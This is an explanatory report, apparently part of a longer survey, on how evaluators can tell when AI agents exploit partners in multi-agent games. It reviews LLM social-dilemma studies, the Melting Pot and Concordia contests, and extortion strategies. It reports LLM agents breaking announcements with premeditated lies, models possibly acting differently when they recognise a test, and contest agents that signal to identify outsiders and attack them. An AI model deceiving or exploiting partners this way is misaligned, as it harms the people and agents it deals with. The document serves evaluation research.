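- An unequal role: the partner's seat pays little whoever plays the others, like a place at the lever in Escape Room.
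- Useful specialisation: the agents divide the work so that the group produces more, and the partner ends up with an unrewarded job, such as cleaning the river.
- A chosen cost: the partner gives something up for the others although it could keep it.
- Open competition: the agents race for a prize that only one of them can win.

Some of these causes can accompany exploitation. For example, even if the group needs somebody to clean, a policy might exploit a partner by always leaving the cleaning to it.

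### Five tests

No standard procedure distinguishes exploitation from these alternatives. The five tests below come from sources including paired comparisons, experiments with fixed partners, and studies in which researchers disabled an action or moved agents to other seats.

| What the evaluator should find | What to run | Main rival it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| The partner loses against the baseline | The same seeds with the tested policy and with a reference policy | Chance, or a role that pays badly under both policies |
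| The tested policy gains | The same runs, comparing the two policies' own returns | Incompetence |
| The gain shrinks when the partner retaliates or the harmful action is unavailable | New runs with a retaliating partner, or without the action | A gain from the tested policy's own productivity |
| The pattern follows the policy when agents swap seats | The same agents in different seats | A favourable seat, or a job that goes with a seat |
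| The loss falls mainly on partners who cooperate or cannot resist | A range of partners | Open competition |

*The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) uses a set-up that suits most of these tests. A language model plays ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against each of four fixed partners. One always cooperates, one always defects, one chooses at random, and one plays tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Suppose the tested policy always defects and the reference policy plays tit-for-tat. With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the expected changes over ten rounds are:

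| Partner | Change for the tested policy | Change for the partner |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | +20 | −30 |
| Chooses at random | +8.25 | −19.25 |
| Always defects | +1 | −4 |
| Tit-for-tat | −16 | −21 |

The tested policy gains most from the partner that always cooperates, and also harms that partner most. It earns 14 instead of 30 against tit-for-tat, because that partner cooperates only once. The policy would look incompetent from this pairing alone, since both sides lose. The partner that always defects loses 4 only because the reference policy would have cooperated with it in the first round.

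Retaliation works as a test only if the tested policy doesn't know when the game will end. If a policy cooperates with tit-for-tat for nine rounds and defects in the tenth and last, it gains 2, its partner loses 3, and the partner has no chance to respond. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) uses 30-round games but tells the model only that there is a good chance of another round. One partner in those games, GRIM, defects for the rest of the game after the model defects once.

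A fixed rule retaliates better than a language model does. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) found in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* that all five models in the main analysis based their next move more on their own previous move than on their partner's. One model, Qwen3 235B, cooperated less after its partner cooperated than after its partner defected.

An evaluator can also disable the harmful action. In the A–B–C–D example, A gained 9 while D lost 5. Suppose A can no longer take apples from D. If D goes back to 10 and A falls from 19 to 14, then 5 points of A's gain came from D. If A stays at 19, its gain came from somewhere else, perhaps from faster harvesting. But a policy that learned to use the action may waste time still trying it, which can lower its return by itself. To measure this effect, the evaluator can disable a harmless action that the policy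 uses equally often.

Swapping seats shows whether an advantage comes from the policy or from the seat. In Gallego's output-maximising programs, whether an agent cleans depends on its number, so the losses fall on whichever agents have the cleaning numbers. If a tested policy gains from every seat while the agents around it lose, its seat doesn't explain the advantage.

Open competition is harder to rule out as the cause of a loss. A fast agent in a race beats slower ones whether or not they have cooperated with it. If a policy gains only from partners who cooperate, it depends on their cooperation and not on speed alone. But defenceless partners also lose fair races, so their losses are weaker evidence of exploitation. In a zero-sum game, calling a win exploitation requires some standard of fair play.

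None of the five tests rules out a loss that the partner chose. A partner that gives equally to everyone has a paired difference of 0, but one that gives more to the tested policy than to the reference will look harmed. The evaluator can check for this by letting the partner refuse and seeing whether it still gives. The tests also don't rule out specialisation if the tested policy is the best harvester from any seat. In that case, the evaluator has to check whether the policy shares the proceeds, and whether the group would produce much less if the policy took a turn at the other job.

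### One model among four others

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, provide enough data to try most of the tests on language models. In one of their games, the diner's dilemma, five agents each order a cheap or an expensive meal and split the bill equally. An example in their prompts implies that switching from cheap to expensive gains an agent 3.8 and costs each of the other four 1.2. If all five order cheap meals, each gets 3, and if all five order expensive ones, each gets 2. In every round the agents write a private plan, announce their orders in turn and then place them. The average payoffs per round were:

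| Group | Each agent in the majority | The odd one out | Team mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five Llama-4-Maverick | 2.99 | – | 2.99 |
| Five GPT-5.2 | 2.00 | – | 2.00 |
| Four GPT-5.2, one Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Four GPT-5.2, one Llama | 2.37 | 0.82 | 2.06 |
| Four Claude Opus 4.6, one Llama | 2.62 | 0.02 | 2.10 |

When Llama replaced one of five GPT agents, the team mean rose slightly, even though Llama earned less than half of what the replaced agent had earned and far less than it did among its own copies. In the games shown in the table, the lone agent announced first. Llama earned even less when it announced last, 0.23 among GPT agents and −0.10 among Claude agents, so going first didn't cause its low earnings. When Claude replaced a GPT agent instead, the other GPT agents didn't gain and Claude didn't lose.

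Whether the GPT agents gained depends on the comparison. They earned 0.37 more each with Llama than with a fifth GPT agent. But Llama agents in the same four seats would have earned 2.99, because agents that all order expensive meals raise one another's bills. Any single GPT agent still earned 3.8 more by ordering an expensive meal than by ordering a cheap one, and Llama paid part of the cost.

Llama may have accepted its loss by choice, which remains a serious alternative to exploitation as an explanation. The payoffs imply that the GPT agents ordered expensive meals in practically every round, as they did among themselves, and that Llama ordered cheap ones in about 31% of rounds. Those cheap orders lowered Llama's payoff by 0.31 × 3.8 = 1.18, which is its whole shortfall from 2.00. Llama could have avoided the loss by ordering expensive meals as the others did.

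Shi and colleagues attribute Llama's cheap orders to the announcements. Llama tended to order a cheap meal when the others had announced cheap meals, as if the announcements were binding, while GPT and Claude treated them as non-binding. If this is right, misleading messages caused the loss, and it is fair to call it exploitation. Running the same groups without announcements would be the strongest check, but all the experiments include them. The result also depends on the game. The payoff gap was at most 0.45 in a public goods game and small in most of the others.

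### The payoff gap between two players

In a symmetric two-player game such as the prisoner's dilemma, a simple identity links the gap between the players' payoffs to one-sided defection. Let a be the share of all rounds in which A defects while B cooperates, and b the share in which B defects while A cooperates. In every other round both players make the same choice and get the same payoff, so

A's average payoff − B's average payoff = (5 − 0) × (a − b)

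Han and colleagues rescale payoffs so that the largest possible gap is 1, and write the size of the gap as

|a − b| = (a + b) − 2 × (the smaller of a and b)

The sum a + b is the total one-sided exploitation, and the gap is the net amount after exploitation in one direction offsets exploitation in the other. If a is 0.30 and b is 0.05, the total is 0.35 and the gap is 0.25, or 1.25 points a round. If both are 0.175, the total is still 0.35, but the gap is zero.

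The gap doesn't show whether A gained relative to a baseline such as mutual cooperation, which gives each player 3. Suppose the shares are 0.30 and 0.05 and the players cooperate in all the other rounds. A then averages 3.45 and B 2.20, so A does better than the baseline and B does worse. If they both defect in the other rounds instead, A averages 2.15 and B 0.90. The gap is still 1.25, but both do worse than the baseline.

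These shares differ from the rate at which a player defects when its partner cooperates. When both players defect in all the other rounds, that rate is 100% for both. B still loses to A because B cooperates in 30% of rounds and A in only 5%.

Han and colleagues checked the identity on 12,000 pairs of language-model agents, each pair playing ten rounds. The gap was zero in 31.9% of pairs, and across all pairs it correlated strongly with total exploitation (r = 0.90). They conclude that inequality within a pair reflects a failure to coordinate, not how the agents prefer to share rewards. This is reasonable for their data because both agents in a pair ran the same model, although in half the pairs one was told to be cooperative and the other selfish. The conclusion doesn't apply to pairs of different models, where one agent may defect on the other in game after game.

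To support a claim about a particular policy, the evaluator should average the signed gap, a − b, over games, so that the gaps cancel out when the players take turns exploiting each other.

### Payoffs for every pairing

When several models play together, one average per model shows who does badly but not against whom. A table of payoffs for every pairing does. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, tested every combination of six language models in four social dilemmas. Their prisoner's dilemma pays 2 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 3 and 0 when only one player defects. Suppose one model always defects and another flips a coin. The expected payoffs of the model in each row are:

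| | Against the defector | Against the coin-flipper |
|---|---|---|
| Defector | 1 | 2 |
| Coin-flipper | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The table contains the comparisons for the first two tests. A coin-flipper gets 1.5 against another coin-flipper but 0.5 against the defector, so facing the defector lowers its payoff by 1. The defector gets 2 against a coin-flipper, where another coin-flipper would get 1.5, so it gains 0.5.

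The results of Tewolde and colleagues resemble those expected from a group of defectors with one coin-flipper, an agent that cooperates at random half the time. They rescaled payoffs so that 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates. In single games with nothing to help them cooperate, the six models averaged 0.07. Five of them defected almost every time and scored between 0.09 and 0.14, while GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time in most of the games and scored −0.13. In the prisoner's dilemma, five defectors and one coin-flipper would average 0.08, with 0.17 for each defector and −0.33 for the coin-flipper. The average in that example is above zero only because the coin-flipper sometimes cooperates.

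The researchers then simulated users switching to the models that earned more. Cooperative models such as GPT-4o disappeared, and the others lost their advantage. GPT-5.2's score fell from 0.14 to 0.02, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell from 0.11 to −0.03, as one would expect if most of their earlier advantage came from cooperative partners.

GPT-4o's own errors also explain some of its loss. In its reasoning, it sometimes identified the action that was better whatever the other player did, but still chose at random to "stay unpredictable". The other models defected against everyone, so nothing suggests that they targeted it specifically. But they gained from its cooperation, which is enough to count as exploitation in the payoff sense that Hughes and colleagues use.

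Large differences between the models remained even when cooperation seemed to work. When the models could agree on contracts with payments between players, the average score rose to 0.80. Two versions of Gemini 3 Flash scored 1.06 and 1.14, more than they would have if everyone had cooperated, while GPT-4o scored 0.45 and Claude 0.56. Claude's score was very uncertain (±0.29), and Tewolde and colleagues describe it as sometimes "overly nice" with contracts, which suggests that its loss was voluntary. The payoffs for each pairing would show which models benefited.

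*CoopEval*'s trust game shows a limit of swapping seats. If the first player trusts the second, the second can return the favour, so that both get 10, or keep everything, so that it gets 20 and the first player gets 0. A model that keeps everything when it plays second cannot do so when it plays first, so the evaluator should instead compare it with other models playing second.

### Agents that end up worse off by accepting incentives

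An earlier experiment used a baseline of what each agent earns without incentives from others. In the method that Yang and colleagues introduced along with Escape Room, an agent can give some of its own reward to another agent to influence what that agent learns. Chelărescu (2021), in *Mitigating Exploitation caused by Incentivization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, measured whether agents did worse with this method than with ordinary independent learning:

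exploitation = the larger of 0 and (return with independent learning − return with incentives)

In a two-agent Escape Room with a reward of 1.1 at the door, independent learners stayed where they were and earned 0. With incentives, one agent collected the reward and stopped giving incentives to the other, which kept pulling the lever and ended below 0. Chelărescu explains that giving incentives reduces the sender's own reward, so the sender learns to stop once the recipient's behaviour has settled.

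This result depends on the low reward at the door. With the usual reward of 10, the independent learners both rushed to the closed door and lost 1 each. A lever-puller that also lost 1 would then show no exploitation, because it would have done no worse than the independent learners.

Two agents in Clean Up produced a larger and more surprising imbalance. Each earned about 5 with independent learning. With incentives, one earned about 100 and the other about -60, so the team mean rose from 5 to 20 while one agent's earnings fell by 65. The agent that ate the apples lost because it paid the cleaner more than it earned, and when it tried to pay less, the cleaner stopped cleaning. An evaluator who assumed that the cleaner was the victim would have misidentified the exploited agent.

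Chelărescu also gave agents an action that rejected incoming payments. In Escape Room this removed both the exploitation and the cooperation, and both agents ended at 0. It wouldn't have helped in Clean Up, where the agent making the payments lost.

These are early results from small games, and the formula covers only the first of the five tests. It would also classify an agent as exploited if the agent simply learned badly with incentives. The Clean Up case is stronger because the other agent gained 95, though the eater's own overspending still explains much of its loss.

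### Whether exploitation requires intent

A policy can gain through a partner's loss without intent. For example, a fixed rule that always defects has no plans, but it exploits every unconditional cooperator it is paired with. The partner loses just as much whether or not the exploitation is intended, so an evaluator who only wants to protect partners doesn't need to establish intent.

Intent matters more for predicting what an agent will do elsewhere. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* warns that apparent cooperation or defection may mean little if an agent isn't competent at pursuing goals. It adds that language models respond strongly to how a game is described and may behave differently if they recognise a test. A harmful pattern that depends on the wording of one prompt is therefore poor evidence of a general strategy.

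When Han and colleagues multiplied every payoff by the same number, which leaves the strategic problem unchanged, Grok 4.20's cooperation rate ranged from 27% to 91%. Qwen3 235B cooperated 7% of the time when told it was cooperative and 80% of the time when told it was selfish. The prompt described a criminal interrogation, and the researchers think Qwen may have taken "cooperative" to mean helping the interrogators. If so, an evaluator who read its defections as selfish would have misunderstood them. Evaluators should therefore repeat the game with other wording and payoff scales before making any claim about intent.

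Reasoning traces, the text in which a model works towards its decision, can help identify exploitation, but they can also miss it or wrongly suggest it. Shi and colleagues found that in the conditions where agents broke their announcements most often, the agents had already stated the deviation in their private plans more than 90% of the time. They call this self-reported premeditation, because the plan is generated text and may not reflect what produced the action. Even a planned lie can be harmless. When five Llama agents played together, they broke their announcements in 98% of cases, but they did this by announcing expensive meals and ordering cheap ones, which benefited everyone.

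Exploitation can also leave little trace in agents' private plans. In the volunteer's dilemma, where all agents lose unless one makes a sacrifice, GPT-5.2 agents broke their announcements in 10% of cases at first and in 33–38% by the fifth round. Shi and colleagues suggest that the agents learned to rely on willing volunteers. Only 4.5% of the broken announcements appeared in the private plans.

An evaluator who looks for hostility in an agent's stated reasons may instead find indifference to the partner. Tewolde and colleagues had a language model sort the reasons agents gave in *CoopEval* into 15 categories. The reasons for most decisions included the agent's own payoff, and almost none included competitiveness.

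Behaviour that depends on the partner's identity can be better evidence of exploitation than a trace. An evaluator can keep a partner's moves fixed and change only what the tested policy knows about the partner, such as its name or whether it can retaliate. If the policy cooperates with partners that can retaliate and defects against those that can't, neither general incompetence nor a fixed habit explains the difference. The same comparison applies to contest entries that recognise members of their own group.

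A difference in treatment can still have more than one explanation. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) told models how similar their partner was to them. In versions of the prisoner's dilemma with larger benefits from cooperation, Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma cooperated nearly 100% of the time once the stated similarity reached 10–30%, while GPT was unaffected. The three models may have been favouring similar partners, or they may have reasonably predicted that a similar agent would make the same choice, in which case cooperating would give them a better outcome than defecting.

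### Comparison with a self-interested player

In *Measuring Cooperation with Counterfactual Planning*, Barnett, Wantlin and Adams (2026) measure cooperation by comparing the actual outcome with the one a self-interested player would have brought about in the same situation, given the other agents' behaviour and a chosen time horizon. Holding the other agents' behaviour fixed makes the comparison simple to compute, because it turns the game into a decision problem for one agent. They applied the measure to several social dilemmas and predator–prey games.

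In the prisoner's dilemma, what a self-interested player would do depends on its partner and on how far ahead it looks. Against a partner that always cooperates, it would defect and leave the partner with 0, so a policy that cooperates raises the partner's payoff by 3 a round. Against tit-for-tat, it would also defect if it looked only one round ahead. If it looked ten rounds ahead, it would cooperate until the last round, because retaliation makes earlier defection unprofitable. Over that longer horizon, a policy that always cooperates with tit-for-tat differs from a self-interested one only in the last round.

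This baseline by itself is too lenient to detect exploitation. A policy that always defects against an unconditional cooperator is the clearest exploiter in the game, yet it leaves its partner no worse off than a self-interested player would. The comparison is more useful for finding harm that self-interest can't explain. Over ten rounds, the same policy leaves a tit-for-tat partner with 9 points, whereas a self-interested player that looked ten rounds ahead would have left it with 27.

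## The Melting Pot contest: high scores and poor returns for partners

In 2023, more than 600 people took part in a contest to build agents that cooperate well with strangers. The contest used games from the Melting Pot suite and ranked the entries by the focal agents' average return. The organisers, Trivedi, Khan and colleagues (2024), report in *Melting Pot Contest* that high-scoring teams often left the other agents with poor returns. The leading teams described how their agents worked, so readers can check how they achieved their high scores.

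### How Melting Pot scores an agent

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) compares the problem to that of a self-driving car company that can't know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or the majority. Melting Pot therefore tests a policy both ways. In resident mode, the focal agents outnumber the background agents. In visitor mode, the focal agents are the minority and often have to fit in with the others' habits. Developers can train on the game for as long as they like, but not with the background agents.

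The contest organisers wanted more than a high focal average. They defined cooperative intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve its goals "in ways that also promote social welfare", and social welfare as the sum of every agent's return. They used only scenarios in which an agent could do both at once. But an agent might also achieve its goals by lowering the background agents' returns, and it would score just as high.

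Melting Pot's creators had already proposed a way to detect this. Leibo and colleagues suggested the two secondary measures described earlier, the background population's average return and the inequality within it, in 2021, and Agapiou and colleagues repeated them in 2022. Their objection to ranking by total return concerned zero-sum games, but all four contest games had mixed incentives, so it didn't apply. The organisers still ranked the teams by the focal average alone.

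### Four games and 51 unseen scenarios

The *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* lists the background agents in the 22 scenarios that teams could study beforehand:

| Game | Agents | What they do | Background agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allelopathic Harvest | 16 | Plant and eat berries, which ripen faster if their colour is dominant | Planters of red or green berries |
| Clean Up | 7 | Clean a river so that apples grow | Altruists, free riders, turn-takers and reciprocators |
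| Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix: Arena | 8 | Collect tokens for cooperating or defecting, then play a round with an agent they meet | Unconditional cooperators, unconditional defectors, and agents that retaliate for good after one to three defections |
| Territory: Rooms | 9 | Claim walls, break into other rooms and remove other agents | Aggressors and agents that do nothing |

The organisers built the background agents to behave in particular ways, not to earn as much as possible. They rewarded each agent for specific events during training, then combined the resulting behaviours with short scripts. For example, one agent in Clean Up cleans only while others are cleaning.

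In the first phase, 73 teams submitted agents and tested them on the public scenarios. The organisers then created 51 new ones. For ten days, teams received scores on 12 of these, nearly a quarter of the final test, and could still change their agents, though they never saw the code. In the final phase, 23 teams each chose up to three submissions, which played 80 episodes of every scenario, and only each team's best submission counted. The organisers rescaled the scores so that 1 matched the best published baseline, and eight of the 23 teams scored higher.

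### How entries recognised their own kind

The organisers found that the top 12 teams' focal agents often did well together but failed to cooperate with the background agents. The problem was worse with hand-written policies than with learned ones. In one recorded game, two focal agents removed the only background agent and then shared the territory.

To treat outsiders differently, an agent has to recognise them. The contest allowed no communication except through actions in the game, so several teams invented signals. One was the team Marlshmallows, whose hand-written policies fit the organisers' description of the winning entry. According to the *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report*, each of the team's agents in Territory: Rooms starts by turning and firing its claiming beam in a fixed sequence, and assumes that any neighbour that doesn't do the same is an outsider. An agent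 can usually see only four of the eight others at the start, so agents that meet later fire the beam as a greeting. An agent that fires more than eight times must be an outsider, because there are only eight others to greet.

The Marlshmallows agents then claim walls that are free or belong to outsiders. If they can reach an outsider, they try to get it within range of the beam that removes it. A removed agent doesn't return for the rest of the episode.

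In Clean Up, the same team's agents line up along the west wall. At step 35, the two nearest the water become cleaners and the others in the line only eat. A cleaner stops cleaning when it sees no more dirt, or when it has recently seen two or three other agents in the water. It therefore leaves the work to any other agents that will do it, including outsiders. Another team, monkey_king, also has its agents line up. If there are four or more, one cleans, one cleans when necessary and the rest eat.

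Not every signal worked. The team rookie planned to mark its agents in Allelopathic Harvest by turning them blue, an unpopular colour, but it had mixed up red and blue and discovered the mistake only on the last day.

Recognising one's own kind can serve a legitimate purpose. Melting Pot draws the focal agents at random, so a developer can't assign jobs in advance and the agents have to divide the work during the game. Lining up is a sensible way to do that. But the score also rewards agents that use the signal to treat outsiders worse. Suppose five focal agents and three unconditional cooperators all play one another in the prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The average payoffs per round are:

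| Focal agents' policy | Each focal agent | Each background agent | Sum over all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate with everyone | 3 | 3 | 24 |
| Defect against everyone | 2.71 | 0.86 | 16.1 |
| Cooperate only with their own kind | 3.86 | 0.86 | 21.9 |

Focal agents that defect against everyone lower their own score because they also hurt one another. If they can recognize one another, they avoid this harm and gain by defecting against the outsiders, although social welfare still falls.

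At least two teams wanted to play the contest's version of the game in this way. MeltingTeam thought the ideal strategy was to cooperate with focal agents and defect against the background population. But its agents learned from images, and the team found the two groups too hard to tell apart, so it trained its agents to cooperate with everyone. The Marlshmallows agents also had no signal in this game for telling the groups apart. They preferred the tokens for defection whoever was nearby, which may help explain why the prisoner's dilemma was one of the winning entry's weakest areas.

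Judging by MeltingTeam's experience, learned policies may have treated background agents better partly because they were less able to identify them. But learning doesn't prevent hostility by itself. The team Tess-v1, for example, trained its Territory agents with a reward of 1 for killing another agent and only 0.75 for capturing a wall.

### How strong the evidence of exploitation is

Trivedi and colleagues compare the background agents' returns with the focal agents' returns. They don't report what the same background agents earned with a reference policy in the focal seats, so we can't tell whether these agents lost relative to a baseline, which is the first of the five tests for exploitation. A gap between the two groups doesn't show such a loss, because an agent that does nothing will earn little whoever it plays with, and an altruist that cleans the river will usually earn less than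 the agents that eat.

Comparing the teams gives better evidence, because all the finalists faced the same 51 scenarios. If the background agents earned less with one team than with another, their built-in behaviour can't fully explain the difference. The finding that background agents often earned poor returns with high-scoring teams rests partly on such a comparison. However, the organisers break these returns down by game but not by type of background agent, so an altruist's loss counts the same as an aggressor's.

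The organisers could still get a proper baseline with the paired procedure by rerunning the 51 scenarios with a published baseline policy in the focal seats. The comparison is simpler because the background agents don't learn during the test.

How to judge the recorded game depends on what type of background agent the two focal agents removed. Trivedi and colleagues don't identify the agent's type or name the game, though the shared territory suggests it was Territory: Rooms. In the public scenarios for that game, the lone visitor among focal agents was either an aggressor or an agent that did nothing. Removing an aggressor could be self-defence, but removing an inactive agent would be an attack on a partner that posed no threat and couldn't resist.

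The teams' own descriptions help separate defence from attack. In Territory: Rooms, each monkey_king agent defends its room between steps 35 and 100, reclaiming its walls if someone paints them and removing intruders. From step 200, it looks into the room above. If most of the walls there are unclaimed, it breaks in, attacks whoever is inside and claims the room. Inactive agents leave their walls unclaimed, so this rule makes them especially likely victims. The Marlshmallows agents don't check whether an outsider is aggressive before attacking it.

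These rules are good evidence that some entries were designed to attack outsiders and try to take their territory. They don't show how often the attacks succeeded or how much they added to the score. An evaluator could find out by disabling the removal beam against background agents. To test whether recognition matters, the evaluator could also have a background agent give the greeting and otherwise behave as before. If the focal agents then left it alone, they had been attacking it because they took it for an outsider, not because of how it behaved.

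The evidence from Clean Up is weaker. In one scenario, the background agents start to clean if a focal agent does. The focal agents line up to identify one another, get the background agents to start cleaning and then only eat apples. The *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* notes that the outcome is not necessarily antisocial. The background agents do unrewarded work, but without any cleaning they would have no apples either. They may still be worse off than if everyone had shared the work.

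### The organisers' lessons

Trivedi and colleagues had expected that learned policies wouldn't exploit the difference between focal and background agents, but they hadn't allowed for hand-written policies, whose developers found the loopholes. They concluded that they should have ranked teams on each game separately, since the top two teams excelled in a few games and did very badly in others. They suspected that the final scenarios were more similar to the public ones than they had intended. They also thought that several measures of social welfare would have discouraged antisocial behaviour better than a single score.

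Whether extra measures help depends on which ones the organisers choose. The sum of all the returns might not have shown the removal of the lone outsider. If a wall gives the same reward whoever owns it, the remaining agents can take over the outsider's walls and keep the total unchanged. The background average would have shown the loss in that game because there was only one background agent. With several background agents, the organisers would also need the lowest individual return or, better, each agent's difference from the baseline run.

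### A reanalysis of the entries' abilities

In *Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), some of the same researchers asked whether the best entries had won by being more cooperative. The organisers had tagged each of the 51 scenarios with the demands it made on an agent, such as reciprocity or following a convention. The reanalysis kept seven of the 16 tags, dropping duplicates and those that didn't go with lower scores. For each entry, a statistical model then estimated

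predicted score = f₁ × f₂ × … × f₇

where each factor f is the entry's ability for that demand if the scenario makes it, and a "base chance" if it doesn't. The base chance is the same for all absent demands, and a high value means that the entry does well when a scenario doesn't require these abilities.

The winning team's best entry had a base chance of 0.84 and a reciprocity ability of 0.42. An entry from the fifth-ranked team had 0.81 and 0.63. In a scenario with none of the seven demands, the model predicts a score of 0.29 for the winner and 0.22 for the other entry, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the scenario demands only reciprocity, the model predicts 0.14 for the winner and 0.18 for the other entry.

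This example fits the wider pattern, in which higher-scoring entries had higher base chances, while some lower-scoring ones were better at reciprocity and at following conventions. The winning team's one outstanding ability was playing as a visitor, at about 0.97. Tešić and colleagues think it plausible that the leading entries, including some learned policies as well as the hand-written winner, gained much of their advantage in scenarios that didn't reward cooperation.

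The abilities are less specific than their names suggest. Some demands appeared in few scenarios, and some tags always appeared together, so the model can't separate teaching from sanctioning. It also doesn't account for which game an entry was playing. More importantly for partners, it uses only the focal agents' scores, so an entry that earned a lot by exploiting reciprocators would receive a high reciprocity rating. The reanalysis is a good reason not to treat a high contest score as proof of cooperation, but without the background agents' scores it can't show whether they lost.

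### The Concordia contest for language-model agents

The successor contest, held in 2024, used Concordia, a system for simulating social situations in text. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues published the results in December 2025 in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*. Each of the 25 teams wrote the memory, prompts and other code around the same small language model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. The agents haggled over fruit, agreed on a pub, decided whether to strike, negotiated an alliance between villages or played short games on a reality show. A "game master" program turned their written actions into events.

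The paper describes the score in two ways. In its general protocol, a focal agent's score is the proportion of all agents in the game that cooperate. In its account of the contest, average individual returns determined the ranking. Exploitation can lower the first measure and raise the second. In a prisoner's dilemma, if the focal agent switches from cooperating to defecting against a cooperator, the proportion of cooperating agents falls from 100% to 50%, but the focal agent's return rises from 3 to 5.

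Smith and colleagues say that defecting typically lowered an agent's own return in these scenarios. If so, the two measures would usually agree. The game master computed the co-players' returns, which would help to check this, but the main results report only the focal agents' scores. The second contest therefore had the same gap that the organisers had identified after the first.

The results show how much a ranking can depend on the partners. In2AI Megamind had the highest rating when the entries played with the organisers' background agents. When the top five entries and a baseline agent then played one another, the entry that had ranked fourth won and Megamind came last, behind the baseline. Megamind may have benefited from background agents that were easier to exploit, coordinated less well with the other finalists, or been unlucky. Returns for each pairing would help to distinguish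 these explanations. Small differences in the ratings also mean little. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Concordia Contest*, a summary from March 2025, counts 15 submissions above the best baseline, but the later statistical analysis found only five significantly better than the baseline agent.

The published analysis comes closest to measuring effects on partners by having a language model read the agents' dialogue and score traits such as fairness, empathy and aggressiveness from 1 to 5. These ratings describe an agent's behavior but don't measure what its partner ends up with. In one haggling game, a seller says she paid two coins for each apple and offers to sell them for one and a half, which would be a loss if she was telling the truth about her costs. The language model's summary praises her flexibility and cooperative intent and calls the result a pragmatic agreement.

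## Exploitation of a partner who still gains

A partner can gain from cooperation and still get an unfairly small share. Comparing its payoff with what it would get alone then shows no harm, and the team mean may be close to its maximum. *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (Press and Dyson, 2012) describes the clearest example, a family of strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

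### How an extortioner fixes the shares

Suppose X is the extortioner and Y is its partner, with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. X remembers only the previous round, so its strategy consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of that round. The table gives a strategy with an extortion factor of 3. The balance is (X's payoff − 1) − 3 × (Y's payoff − 1).

| Previous round | X's payoff | Y's payoff | Balance | Chance that X cooperates next |
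|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 3 | 3 | −4 | 22/26 |
| X cooperated, Y defected | 0 | 5 | −13 | 13/26 |
| X defected, Y cooperated | 5 | 0 | +7 | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

X's chance of cooperating is 1 + balance/26 if it has just cooperated and balance/26 if it has just defected. On average, then, X's cooperation changes from one round to the next by 1/26 of the balance. Over a long game these changes must average zero, because X's cooperation can't keep rising or falling. The balance therefore also averages zero, which means that

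X's average payoff − 1 = 3 × (Y's average payoff − 1)

This argument holds whatever Y does. Y can change how much both players gain over mutual defection, but X's gain is always three times Y's. Press and Dyson derive the same relation from a determinant that X can set to zero, so these are called zero-determinant strategies. Press and Dyson also prove that a longer memory gives Y no advantage. To use a different extortion factor, X replaces the 3 in the balance with that factor and divides by a number large enough to keep all four probabilities between 0 and 1.

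If Y always cooperates, X cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11 and defects in the other 4. X then averages 3.73 and Y 1.91. Their mean is 2.82, or 94% of what they would get from mutual cooperation. Y is 0.91 above mutual defection but 1.09 below mutual cooperation. Larger factors reduce Y's payoff much faster than they reduce the mean:

| Extortion factor | X | Y, always cooperating | Mean | Y's share of the gain over mutual defection |
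|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 50% |
| 3 | 3.73 | 1.91 | 2.82 | 25% |
| 5 | 3.94 | 1.59 | 2.76 | 17% |
| Limit for very large factors | 4.33 | 1 | 2.67 | 0% |

Even in the limit, where Y gains nothing from cooperating, the mean payoff is 89% of its value under mutual cooperation. Press and Dyson point out that Y would then have no incentive to cooperate, so X has to leave Y some gain.

### Partners who give in, refuse or adapt

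Against an extortioner X that never changes its strategy, its partner Y earns most by always cooperating. Press and Dyson simulated a Y that changed its strategy in small steps to raise its own score, while X used an extortion factor of 5. In every run, Y's changes raised X's score to its maximum of 3.94, although they couldn't prove that this always happens. A partner that learns only from its own return can therefore learn to accept the smaller share. Because its return rises as it learns, its learning curve doesn't reveal the problem.

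Other partners do worse against a factor of 3. The long-run averages are:

| Partner's rule | Extortioner | Partner |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 3.73 | 1.91 |
| Chooses at random | 2.56 | 1.52 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 2.36 | 1.45 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 |
| Always defects | 1 | 1 |

Tit-for-tat scores 1 because it keeps the two players' long-run scores equal, and the only equal scores that satisfy the extortioner's relation are 1 and 1. In every row, the extortioner's gain over 1 is three times its partner's. An evaluator can look for this pattern by pairing a tested policy with several partners and comparing the gains. *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma* explains that the formal definition requires an exact algebraic relation between the probabilities of cooperating. A learned policy would probably satisfy it only approximately.

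A partner can refuse to cooperate in the hope of better terms. Press and Dyson compare this to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other can reject it, leaving both with nothing. If Y stops cooperating, it loses 0.91 a round and X loses 2.73. If X then becomes fair, Y gains 1.09 a round, so Y recovers its losses from 100 rounds of refusal after about 83 rounds of fair play. If X never changes, refusing only makes both worse off.

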